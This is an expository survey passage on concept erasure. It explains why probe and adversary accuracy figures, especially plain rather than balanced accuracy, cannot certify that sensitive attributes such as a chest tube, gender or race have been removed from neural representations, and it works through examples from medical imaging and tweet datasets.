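# Whether accuracy measures can certify removal of information from learned representations

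## What does it mean to remove information from a representation?

Concept erasure is the attempt to remove one piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the numbers that a neural network computes about an input, while keeping those numbers useful for other purposes. Researchers usually support a claim of success by training a classifier to guess the gender from the altered numbers and reporting that its accuracy is no better than chance. In related work, researchers try to remove the traces of deliberate tampering with the input, and their evidence is usually that the network is as accurate on tampered inputs as on untouched ones. Whether such accuracy figures can prove that the information is gone depends partly on how removal is defined.

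### Encoders, representations and their recipients

A network that classifies images has two parts. The encoder, which usually contains most of the layers, turns the image into a representation. The representation is a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers), which many papers call an embedding. A task head, often only a layer or two, turns the representation into an answer. The head's only input is the vector, so many heads can use the same encoder, and the people who build the heads never need to see the images.

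*Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset* (Sellergren, Kiraly et al., 2023) released vectors of this kind, with 4,096 numbers per image, for more than 370,000 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The encoder had learned to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, but recipients can use its vectors to train classifiers for particular findings without specialized hardware. Privacy law is another reason to share vectors. Hospitals may not freely exchange raw patient notes, so *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (Friedrich, Köhn et al., 2019) proposed that they pool representations of the notes instead.

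Suppose a hospital releases vectors of its chest X-rays so that others can build detectors for pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. He, Li and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The hospital means to share only the diagnosis, but some patients have a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. The diagnosis is the task label, W, and the presence of a tube is the attribute, Z. A clinic that takes part in the release could train a classifier on its own patients' vectors and tube records, then use it to infer which other patients had tubes.

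### What counts as removed

The strictest standard is statistical independence. Write E for the representation. E and Z are independent if the vectors of patients with a tube follow exactly the same distribution as the vectors of patients without one. Equivalently,

P(Z = 1 | E) = P(Z = 1).

A tube is visible in 1,423 of the Dunedin images, or 7.4%. Under independence, someone who has studied a patient's vector should still put the chance of a tube at 7.4%, whatever the vector looks like. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, state the same condition as zero mutual information:

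I(E; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | E) = 0,

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the attribute beforehand and H(Z | E) is the uncertainty left over once the representation is known. If E is independent of Z, so is anything that a recipient could compute from E. Even the optimal adversary, meaning the best possible predictor of the attribute with no limit on its form, then does no better than a person who has never seen the vector.

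A hospital could make its vectors independent of the attribute by replacing them all with zeros, but the vectors would then be useless. Simai and colleagues therefore also require the new representation to keep as much information about the original as any independent representation could. They prove that both requirements can be met perfectly when the rest of the content is statistically independent of the attribute, an assumption they call idealized. The Dunedin data are far from meeting it. In those data, 88% of the images with a tube also show a pneumothorax, against 11% of the images without one, so any vector that reveals the diagnosis also reveals something about the tube. This is why He and colleagues separately measure conditional leakage, which is what the vector reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis already reveals.

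Many methods aim for less than independence. A representation is guarded if no classifier in a stated family can predict the attribute better than one that ignores the representation. For linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, He and colleagues define "better" as a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function. This kind of guardedness holds exactly when the two groups have the same average vector, a much weaker condition than independence. For example, a representation could be a single number that is always 0 for patients without a tube and either −1 or +1, equally often, for patients with one. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier that minimizes such a loss can only learn to make the same guess for every patient, but a classifier that squares the number can identify every patient with a tube.

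A weaker aim is that one particular model should not use the attribute in its output. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for this that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. The tester finds the direction in representation space that separates examples of a concept from random examples, moves a representation a tiny step in that direction, and measures how much the output changes. A pneumothorax head might pass this test for chest tubes even though the tube can still be detected perfectly from the vector, and the next recipient will train a different head, which could use it. If the representation has no information about the tube, no head can use it, so only the representation matters for a hospital that is giving its vectors away.

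### Attributes and traces of attacks

The chest tube is a sensitive attribute, a fact about the patient that the image happens to show. The other kind of unwanted information comes from tampering. An attacked input, usually called an adversarial example, is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model err. In the standard attack, the attacker computes how each pixel affects the model's loss, changes all the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the image back to within a fixed distance ε of the original if necessary, and repeats. The altered X-ray can look identical to the original and still cause a detector to miss the pneumothorax.

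An adversarial attack that changes a classifier's answer usually changes the representation first. Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, reason that if a classifier can tell clean inputs from attacked ones by their representations, the attack has changed those representations significantly, and they train the encoder to prevent this. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, pursue the same goal and point out that when the representations of clean and attacked inputs have the same distribution, even the best classifier can only guess which is which. Identical distributions meet the independence standard, with Z = 1 for an attacked input and Z = 0 for a clean one.

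The analogy is limited because whether a patient has a tube does not depend on the encoder, whereas an attacker builds each attack against a particular model, so the attacked inputs change as the encoder trains. People also remove attributes mostly for privacy or fairness, but remove the trace of an attack to get correct answers. One shared representation can need both kinds of removal. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (2024) considers an opponent who obtains the vectors but not the encoder, and who both infers private attributes and attacks inputs.

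### Two ways of removing information

One way is to train the encoder against an opponent. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed this approach to help a classifier carry over from one kind of data to another, for example from reviews of one type of product to reviews of another. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied it to the race, gender and age of people who write tweets. Three networks learn together: the encoder h, the task head c, and a training adversary a, which predicts the attribute from the representation. For an input x with task label w and attribute z, the objective has two parts:

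- the adversary minimizes L(a(h(x)), z);
- the encoder and the task head minimize L(c(h(x)), w) − λ · L(a(h(x)), z).

L is a loss, which is large when a prediction is bad, and λ sets how much the removal counts relative to the task. The adversary's loss appears in both lines with opposite signs, so the adversary learns to find chest tubes while the encoder learns to make the adversary worse at finding them without ruining the diagnosis.

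Ordinary training software minimizes one quantity, so the minus sign is awkward to implement. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a solution, the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation on unchanged when the network computes its predictions, but multiplies the training signal, called the gradient, by −λ as it travels backward. For each weight in the network, the gradient is the rate at which the loss would change if the weight increased. Suppose the gradient of the adversary's loss is −0.2 for some weight in the encoder. Ordinary training would increase this weight to lower the loss, which would make the tube easier to detect. With λ = 1, the encoder receives +0.2 instead, so training decreases the weight and the tube becomes harder to detect. The adversary's own weights are on the other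 side of the layer, so they get the normal gradient.

Levi and colleagues use gradient reversal with a classifier that separates clean from attacked inputs. Bashivan and colleagues alternate between updating the encoder and updating such a classifier, with a separate classifier for each task class. Friedrich and colleagues penalize the distance between the adversary's loss and the loss of random guessing, rather than pushing the adversary's loss up without limit. This makes sense because an adversary that is reliably wrong is still using the information, and flipping its answers would make them right.

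The other way is to edit finished representations without changing the encoder. This suits a hospital that computes its vectors with a public encoder it cannot retrain. The simplest edits are linear and delete the directions along which the groups differ. One of them, LEACE, has an exact formula with a guarantee against linear classifiers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, also try to guard against nonlinear classifiers. They pass the vectors through a series of small encoders, each trained to lower a measure of statistical dependence on the attribute. With suitable settings, the true value of this measure is zero only under independence, but in practice they have to estimate it from a sample.

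Simai and colleagues use the same measure in a different design. Their encoder compresses the original vector into a new one, and a decoder then tries to rebuild the original from the new vector and the attribute. Because the decoder gets the attribute separately, the new vector doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty on dependence discourages the encoder from including it.

### The numbers that people report

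The usual way to check the result of either procedure is to train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the frozen representation. Elazar and Goldberg call this classifier an attacker, although it alters no inputs. They used one to test how well the adversarial training had worked, and found that a training adversary's failure to predict the attribute is poor evidence of removal.

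"Adversarial accuracy" has two nearly opposite meanings. In work on removing attributes, it is the share of cases in which a classifier, the adversary, guesses the attribute correctly, and the designers hope for 50% when the attribute is binary and balanced. In work on attacks, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it as the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack, and the designers hope for a number near 100%. ("Adversarial training" is also ambiguous, as it can mean training against a classifier or training on attacked inputs.) It is safer to use "the training adversary's accuracy" and "the probe's accuracy" for guesses about the attribute, and "clean accuracy" and "attacked accuracy" for task performance on unaltered and attacked inputs.

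Accuracy is also only one of several measures in use. The examples below concern the chest tube, with natural logarithms.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct answers | Answering "no tube" every time is right for 17,814 of 19,237 images: 92.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the accuracies on images with and without a tube | The same constant answer scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50% |
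| AUROC | Probability that a random image with a tube gets a higher score than a random image without one, counting ties as half | Tube images score 0.9 and 0.4, the others 0.5 and 0.2: three of the four pairs are in the right order, so 0.75 |
| Entropy, H(Z) | Average negative logarithm of the probability of the attribute's actual value, before anyone sees the representation | 0.264 when 7.4% of images have a tube; 0.693 for an even split |
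| Cross-entropy loss | Average negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to the true answer | Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for the true answers on two images: (0.105 + 0.511) / 2 = 0.308 |

Plain accuracy can mislead when an attribute is rare. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) points out that a constant guess then has a small error. In the Dunedin data, always answering "no tube" has an accuracy of 92.6%, though it finds none of the tubes. A classifier that answers "tube" for every patient with a pneumothorax finds 88% of them, yet its accuracy is only 89.0%. Balanced accuracy ranks this classifier higher, at 88.6% compared with 50% for the constant answer.

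The lowest cross-entropy loss that any predictor can achieve from the representation is H(Z | E), so the representation and the attribute are independent exactly when the optimal adversary's loss equals H(Z), which is 0.264 for the chest tube. In practice, a tester has only a probe of some particular form, which may reach a loss of 0.264 either because the vectors contain no information about the tube or because the probe could not extract it.

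The same gap affects every measure in the table. Independence is a claim about all possible classifiers and the whole patient population, but each reported number comes from one classifier and a limited set of images. The hospital therefore needs to know which of these numbers, from what kind of classifier and on whose X-rays, would justify saying that the information about the tubes is gone.

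## What would an accuracy figure have to measure to prove removal?

The balanced accuracy of the optimal adversary over the whole population would prove that a binary attribute has been removed if it were exactly 50%, because the representation and the attribute would then be independent. Reported figures usually come from a different classifier and only a sample of the population, and they often use a different kind of accuracy. Each of these differences can hide information about the attribute that remains in the representation.

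### The optimal adversary

Suppose first that the encoder has a limited number of possible outputs, so that many patients share each one. Write p₁(e) for the share of patients with a chest tube whose representation is e, and p₀(e) for the same share among patients without a tube. An adversary who sees e has to guess "tube" or "no tube". Each group counts for half of the balanced accuracy, so guessing "tube" at e contributes p₁(e)/2 to it, and guessing "no tube" contributes p₀(e)/2. The optimal adversary therefore guesses the group in which e is more common, as Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, prove. Adding up over all values of e gives its balanced accuracy:

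BA* = ½ Σ max(p₀(e), p₁(e)).

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the distance between them. The p₀ values add up to 1 and so do the p₁ values, which leaves

BA* = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |p₀(e) − p₁(e)|.

TV is the total variation distance between the two groups' representations. It is 0 when the groups have identical distributions and 1 when no output occurs in both groups. If an encoder has two outputs, and 60% of tube patients but only 40% of the others get the first, then TV is 0.2 and the optimal adversary's balanced accuracy is 60%. The same result holds for continuous vectors, with integrals in place of the sums.

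If BA* is exactly ½, TV must be 0. A sum of absolute values is zero only when every term is zero, so each output must be equally common in both groups, which means the output is independent of the attribute. This holds regardless of how the adversary works or how rare the attribute is.

### The effect on later decisions

The same figure limits how differently any later classifier can treat the two groups. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on the released vectors, and it recommends a follow-up scan for 30% of patients with a tube and 20% of patients without one. The difference between these rates, here 10 points, is the demographic parity gap. Now treat each recommendation as a guess that the patient has a tube. The guess is right for 30% of the tube patients and 80% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is 55%. In general, a classifier with gap g has a balanced accuracy of ½ + g/2 when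 someone uses it this way. (If it recommends more scans for patients without a tube, reverse the guesses.) No guess can beat the optimal adversary, so for every classifier that anyone could train on the vectors,

parity gap ≤ 2BA* − 1.

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, first linked unequal outcomes to balanced error in this way, for tabular data such as promotion and credit records. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, proved the bound for every decision based on a representation. They also showed that the bound is tight, because the optimal adversary is a possible decision rule with a gap of exactly 2BA* − 1. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, gave the short proof by reversing guesses.

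The bound also gives a minimum BA* when the parity gap is known. In the Dunedin data, a perfect pneumothorax detector would have a parity gap of 77 points between images with and without a tube, so any vector that allows perfect diagnosis must have a BA* of at least 88.6% for the tube, however it was edited.

A BA* slightly above 50% is a much weaker guarantee than exactly 50%, because it bounds the differences between rates but not their ratios. Suppose 1% of tube patients get a special vector that nobody else gets, and the two groups are otherwise identical. TV is then 0.01 and BA* is 50.5%, so no classifier can have a parity gap of more than one point. But anyone who sees the special vector knows for certain that the patient had a tube, so these few patients lose all privacy about it even though the average patient loses almost none.

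Ratios also matter in law. A US hiring guideline treats it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. An employer who selects 4% of one group and 5% of the other is at this limit, but guessing group membership from the selections would give a balanced accuracy of only 50.5%. Feldman and colleagues point out that their test becomes ineffective as selection rates approach zero. McNamara and colleagues prove a separate bound for ratios, which depends on the single most revealing value of the representation.

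### A probe gives only a lower bound

Nobody can run the optimal adversary on ordinary neural representations. It compares how common a vector is in each group, but with thousands of continuous numbers in each vector, practically every patient's vector is unique, so counting can't show how common it is. Balunović and colleagues note that the calculation is intractable for standard encoders even if the input distribution is known, because many different inputs can lead to the same vector.

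Testers train a probe instead. The probe is one of the classifiers that the optimal adversary is at least as good as, so

balanced accuracy of the probe ≤ BA*.

A probe's accuracy can prove that an attribute has leaked, but it can't by itself prove that the attribute was removed. If a probe has a balanced accuracy of 85% on the population, then BA* is at least 85% and the attribute has leaked. If the probe scores 50%, BA* could still be anything from 50% to 100%.

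The difference can be large in practice. Balunović and colleagues tested a published removal method on Adult, a dataset of US census records. Adversaries of the type used in training guessed the attribute with 50.00% accuracy. After a simple preprocessing step, another adversary reached 85.18% on the same representations.

Feldman and colleagues' procedure for certifying a dataset has the same weakness. They train a classifier to predict the protected attribute and declare the data safe if its balanced error is high enough. Their argument that the certificate is correct assumes that the classifier is optimal. They cannot meet this assumption because finding even the best linear classifier by this measure is NP-hard (no efficient method is known), so they use an approximation. They also observe that a better classifier is a more sensitive detector, so a dataset that passes now could fail later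 when tested with a better classifier, even if the data has not changed.

McNamara and colleagues warn that someone who cares only about the task may prefer a weak learner because it makes the representation look fair. A hospital that wants to release its vectors has a similar incentive if it chooses its own probe. One partial check is to train the same kind of probe on the original vectors. If it detects the tubes easily there but fails on the edited vectors, the edit has had some effect, though the information may still be there in a form that this probe cannot use.

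### When one group is larger

The trouble with plain accuracy for rare attributes would remain even if the tester could run the best possible classifier. Suppose that 20% of people have Z = 1. The representation has two values, a and b, which are equally common. Among people with a, 35% have Z = 1, and among people with b, 5% do. For 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| Representation | Z = 1 | Z = 0 | Share with Z = 1 |
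|---|---|---|---|
| a | 175 | 325 | 35% |
| b | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |

With or without the representation, the best guess is Z = 0 for everyone, because even among people with a, most have Z = 0. That guess is right 80% of the time, so judged by plain accuracy, the representation seems to add nothing.

But someone with a is seven times as likely to have Z = 1 as someone with b. An adversary who guesses Z = 1 for a and Z = 0 for b is right for 175 of the 200 people with Z = 1 (87.5%) and 475 of the 800 with Z = 0 (59.4%), a balanced accuracy of 73.4%. This rule's plain accuracy is only 65%, so a tester who picked the probe with the highest plain accuracy would discard it. A downstream classifier that approved everyone with a would have a parity gap of 47 points. The mutual information is about 0.11 bits, because knowing the representation reduces the average uncertainty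 about Z from 0.72 bits to 0.61 bits.

Plain accuracy does not detect this because it improves only if some value of the representation changes the best guess. For a rare attribute, that value must raise the attribute's probability above 50%. McNamara and colleagues prove that the optimal rule for balanced accuracy compares the probability with the base rate instead. Here 35% is above the 20% base rate, so the adversary guesses Z = 1. Madras and colleagues give a similar example with a 95% majority, where a classifier that guesses the more probable group always picks the majority, although the best possible balanced accuracy is 68.4%.

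Plain accuracy can hide even more when the attribute is rarer. Suppose a classifier could use the hospital's edited vectors to identify a set of 2,846 Dunedin images, all 1,423 with a tube and 1,423 without. Answering "tube" for that set and "no tube" for the rest would find every tube but raise 1,423 false alarms. The plain accuracy would be 92.6%, the same as for answering "no tube" every time, and no classifier could do better if the vectors contained no other clue. The balanced accuracy would be 96%.

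Some published claims of removal rely on plain accuracy. In *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019) altered the Adult records until a classifier's accuracy at guessing gender fell from about 85% to about 66%. They describe this result as no better than a random guess, because men make up 66% of the test data, and conclude that the new representation hides gender effectively. That conclusion doesn't follow, because even if no classifier could exceed 66% plain accuracy, the best achievable balanced accuracy could be as high as 74%.

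Their theory has the same gap. They consider a family of loss functions that runs from the logarithmic loss to the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, and they state that an adversary gains nothing from the representation only if the representation is independent of the attribute. This is true for the logarithmic loss but false for the 0-1 loss. In the example with a and b, the best adversary under the 0-1 loss gains nothing even though the two are dependent.

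Madras and colleagues are more careful and report the base rate next to their result. They tried to remove information about whether a patient was over 70 from health insurance records. A probe could then predict this with 76.1% accuracy, compared with roughly 74% for a constant guess. Different patterns of error could produce this two-point gain. If the probe rarely guessed the minority group and was always right when it did, its balanced accuracy would be about 54%. If it found everyone in the minority group but made more false alarms, its balanced accuracy would be about 84% with the same overall accuracy. A report should therefore give the accuracy on each group.

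When the two groups are equally large, plain and balanced accuracy are the same and this problem disappears. One result in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) depends on this condition. The paper defines an accuracy-based kind of guardedness, in which no classifier in a family gains more than ε in accuracy over the best guess without the representation. It proves that if this holds for linear classifiers and the groups are equally large, the predictions of any binary linear classifier differ between the groups by at most 4ε. This measure adds the differences for both possible predictions, so the parity gap is at most 2ε, which equals 2BA* − 1 when BA* is ½ + ε. The result fails when the groups are unequal. In the example with a and b, the gain in accuracy is zero but the parity gap is 47 points.

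### Accuracy below one half

For a binary attribute with equally large groups, a training adversary or probe with an accuracy of 30% reveals as much as one with 70%, though a score so far below chance can be mistaken for especially thorough removal. If a classifier is wrong for 70 people out of 100, reversing all its answers makes it right for those 70. Madras and colleagues use the same step in their proof. The optimal adversary can always reverse a bad guess, so BA* is never below 50%, and a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 30% proves that BA* is at least 70%.

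Removal should therefore be judged by how far balanced accuracy is from 50%, in either direction. Plain accuracy can be far from 50% even when a classifier reveals nothing about Z. If 20% of people have Z = 1, a classifier that always answers Z = 1 has a plain accuracy of 20% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

A tester should use one set of cases to decide whether to reverse the answers and a separate set to measure accuracy. If the same cases are used for both, even random guesses will seem slightly informative, because the tester will always report the higher of the original and reversed accuracies.

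### How many cases the test needs

All of these figures are also estimates from a sample. If a classifier's true accuracy is 50%, its accuracy on 1,000 independent cases has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158,

or about 1.6 points. Roughly 95% of such tests will give a result between 47% and 53%. A score of 52% is thus weak evidence of a leak, and a score of 50% cannot rule out a true accuracy of 52%. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to 0.1 points would take 250,000 of them.

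Rare attributes make this worse, because accuracy on the smaller group depends on few people. A random sample of 1,000 Dunedin images would include about 74 with a tube. For a classifier that guesses at random, the standard error of the balanced accuracy would be about 3 points, nearly twice as large as with equal groups.

A finite test can show that an accuracy is probably below some level, but not that it is exactly 50%. If the accuracy is a probe's, that bound applies only to the probe and not to the optimal adversary. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023) bound the optimal adversary's accuracy by restricting the encoder to a small set of possible outputs and counting how often each group gets each one.

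### How small leaks add up

A leak too small to matter for one vector can matter a great deal when a recipient has many vectors from the same person. Elazar and Goldberg worked with tweets, and one author may write hundreds. Suppose a probe guesses an author's gender correctly from 55% of tweet vectors, for men and women alike, and its errors on different tweets are independent once the gender is fixed. A recipient with vectors for 101 tweets by one author can take a majority vote of the probe's guesses. The expected number of correct guesses is 55.6, with a standard deviation of about 5. The vote is right if at least 51 guesses are correct, which happens about 84% of the time.

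With 1,001 tweets, the vote is right more than 99.9% of the time. Even if accuracy is only 51% per tweet, which a test on 1,000 cases could easily fail to distinguish from chance, a vote over 10,001 tweets is right about 98% of the time.

Assuming that the probe's errors are independent probably overstates the gain from voting. One author's tweets share topics and habits of style, so a probe that is wrong about one tweet is more likely to be wrong about the next. If it made the same mistake on all of an author's tweets, voting would not help at all. The real gain should fall between zero and the gain calculated under independence.

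The parity bound also applies only to the unit the tester measured. If BA* is 55% for single tweets, no decision based on one tweet can have a parity gap above 10 points, but a decision based on 101 independent tweets could have a gap of almost 70. A hospital that releases several X-rays per patient therefore has to test what all of a patient's vectors reveal together.

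## Why is a training adversary at chance not enough?

A training adversary works against an encoder that keeps changing, so it can score 50% even when the current vectors clearly encode the attribute. A probe trained after the encoder has stopped changing often does better, even with the same design as the adversary.

### A moving target

Suppose the hospital trains its encoder against an adversary that is trained to detect chest tubes from the encoder's vectors. If the adversary were trained fully on the current vectors and still did no better than chance, that would be good evidence that no classifier of its type could detect the tubes. But training the adversary fully after every small change to the encoder would take far too long, so in practice both networks are updated in small steps, together or in turns. The encoder only has to defeat the adversary in its current state, and that adversary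 has learned only from earlier versions of the encoder.

In an extreme case, the encoder could store whether a patient has a tube as a single number, +1 for patients with a tube and −1 for everyone else. The adversary learns that a positive number means a tube. The encoder then flips the sign, and the adversary is wrong about every patient. By the time it has learned the new rule, the encoder has flipped the sign back. The adversary's rule is always out of date, although every version of the vectors identifies every patient with a tube. When training ends, the sign stays fixed, and a probe can reach 100% accuracy after seeing a few labelled examples.

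A careful tester would notice an adversary that is always wrong, because reversing its answers makes it always right. But a small change to the example brings the adversary's accuracy to exactly 50%. Suppose the vector also shows the patient's sex, half the patients in each group are women, and the encoder flips the sign for women only. After each flip, the adversary is right about every man and wrong about every woman. A probe with a hidden layer can learn to read the number one way for men and the other way for women, so it still reaches 100%.

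Real encoders need not cycle this neatly to have the same problem. Consider an adversary that takes a weighted sum of the vector e, with weights a, and turns it into a probability p that the patient has a tube. If z is 1 for a tube and 0 otherwise, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the vector is

(p − z) · a.

The training signal therefore pushes the vector only along a, the direction the adversary currently uses, and does not remove information stored in other directions. If the adversary gives every patient the same probability, a is zero and the signal disappears. So when an adversary is at chance, removal may have stopped before all the information was gone.

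### Removing race, gender and age from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg measured the gap between adversary and probe in 2018. Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and was then standard for language. They deleted the emojis and user names from tweets, then trained the encoder to predict either whether the emojis had been happy or sad, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's race, gender and age, each with two values. The race labels were predicted from the author's location and choice of words, so they largely tracked dialect.

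They balanced the data so that guessing would score 50% on every task and attribute. The adversary and the probe were both small networks with one hidden layer of 300 units. Both were trained on the same tweets and tested on about 10,000 others.

In the case of sentiment and race, the adversary hovered around 50% throughout training. After 50 passes through the data it scored 49.0%, but a new probe on the same encoder's vectors scored 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets the standard error is about half a point, so luck cannot explain the difference. The adversary also stayed close to 50% in the other three cases, and the probe beat it each time:

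| Task | Attribute | Probe's accuracy, encoder trained without an adversary | Probe's accuracy, encoder trained with one | Task accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some information. It cut the probe's advantage over guessing from 14.5 points to 6.0 for sentiment and race, but only from 10.1 to 8.5 for gender. Someone who looked only at the adversary would have thought that removal had worked about equally well in both cases.

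Overfitting alone does not explain the leakage, because the encoder had not removed the information even from its own training tweets. The probe did do better on 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, where it reached 59.7% for race. But when Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, the probes still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. This is consistent with an adversary that lags behind, though the experiment did not measure the lag.

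Rare words seem to have been part of the problem too. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten probes classified correctly. These tweets contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly. Training adjusts a word's vector only when the word occurs, so an encoder gets few chances to remove what a rare word reveals about the tweet's author.

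### Stronger adversaries

An obvious response is to make the adversary harder to beat. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, other values of λ (the weight of removal relative to the task), and groups of two to ten adversaries with different starting weights. The table gives the best result of each kind, as the probe's distance from 50% in percentage points:

| Training adversary | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
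|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| More units | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Another λ | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Several adversaries | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Groups of adversaries helped in all three cases. This makes sense if each adversary uses a different direction in the vectors, because the encoder then has to remove information from several directions at once. But no setting brought the probe down to chance, and none was best in every case. An adversary with 5,000 units left the probe 10.2 points above chance for age, worse than the 9.4 points with no adversary. Raising λ or adding more adversaries also made training unstable. With λ = 5 the sentiment classifier never exceeded 50%, and with ten adversaries the encoder could not learn its task.

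These best results also make removal look somewhat more successful than it is. Someone who tries a dozen settings and keeps the one with the lowest probe score is partly selecting for luck, and should check that setting by training another probe on new data.

### Does the leak carry over to other people?

In a critical follow-up, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments and asked whether the probes had learned anything general. The original tweets came from only 436 people, with up to 1,000 tweets each, so a random split could put the same person's tweets in both the training and the test data. A probe might then recognize a person's favourite topics without learning anything about how men and women write.

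When Barrett and colleagues kept the authors separate, the probes scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age after adversarial training. They then tested the same probes on five other collections of tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts. Accuracy was between 48.3% and 52.6% for gender, while for age it was near 50% on reviews and social media but 55.1% on blogs. Probes for encoders trained without an adversary also mostly failed on the new texts, so much of the leak that the 2018 paper found for gender and age was probably specific to its sample. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, and they describe their findings as separate from the 2018 paper's main claim that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

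How much this reassures the hospital depends on who receives the vectors. If a probe trained on Dunedin patients fails in another city, a recipient there without tube records can't use it, but a clinic with its own records can train a new one. Barrett and colleagues trained all their probes on the original collection of tweets, so they did not test what a new probe could learn from labelled examples in each new collection.

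### Recovering what an encoder has hidden

Around the same time, Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, ran a similar test on health records, images and text. Their probe had the same architecture as the training adversary, with two hidden layers. They point out that earlier work found much smaller leaks because it tested similar representations with logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary the encoder had already learned to defeat.

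They also developed de-censoring, a way to extract more information about the attribute from the vectors. The tester first trains a separate network to predict the attribute from raw inputs. The tester then trains a translator to turn each censored vector into the vector that network computes for the same input, and uses the probe on the translated vectors. When the probe is applied to a new person, the translator receives only that person's censored vector. It cannot add information about them, so any extra accuracy comes from information in the censored vector that the ordinary probe missed.

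| Data | Attribute | Always giving the most common answer | Probe, ordinary vectors | Probe, after adversarial training | Probe, with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Age range | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | over 40% |
| Photos of places | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
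| Tweets | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.5% |
| Yelp reviews | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |

Adversarial training barely affected the health records. It lowered the probe's accuracy on race in the UTKFace images by about 9 points, but translation restored 6 of them. For identity in FaceScrub, translation was more accurate than the ordinary probe even on uncensored vectors, so the probe had understated the leak even before censoring.

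Song and Shmatikov found that a stronger adversarial penalty did not solve the problem. On FaceScrub and the tweets, it hurt performance on the main task, while the probe did about as well as before or slightly worse. On UTKFace and the Yelp reviews, the probe became more accurate. They suggest that the adversary may have come to dominate training, making the censoring counterproductive. Penalizing an estimate of mutual information instead of using an adversary lowered the probe's accuracy on scene types to 2.3%, but this method usually reduced accuracy on the main task more. In one task, recognizing people in photo albums, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 29.6%.

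### Hidden from one kind of classifier

Even an adversary that kept up perfectly with the encoder would only test for information that its own type of classifier can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, examined this by training representations against one family of classifiers and attacking them with another. They used three families:

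- a weighted vote among the training examples, with weights that depend on their distance from the new vector;
- neural networks with two layers;
- neural networks with three layers and a slightly different activation function.

Xu and colleagues used the Adult census records, with gender as the attribute; German credit records, with age; and the Heritage health records, with 18 combinations of age and gender. For each dataset, they trained a representation against each family and then attacked it with all three. Each family usually extracted the least from the representation trained against it. In one case, the groups looked evenly mixed in a plot of a representation trained against the weighted vote, but a two-layer network could still predict the attribute with an AUROC of 0.857.

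This result is more worrying because the two kinds of neural network differ only slightly. A hospital can't assume that an encoder which defeats one network will also defeat a similar one that a recipient chooses.

In a more recent example, *FairSplit* (2026) describes a method that divides a representation into a part that should carry the sensitive attribute and a "fair" part that should not. On image features from CLIP, a widely used public encoder, a linear probe predicted the attribute from the fair part with a balanced accuracy of 50–64%, but a probe with two hidden layers recovered it in every setting. The paper therefore describes the method as reducing dependence on the attribute rather than removing it.

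### Testing a frozen encoder

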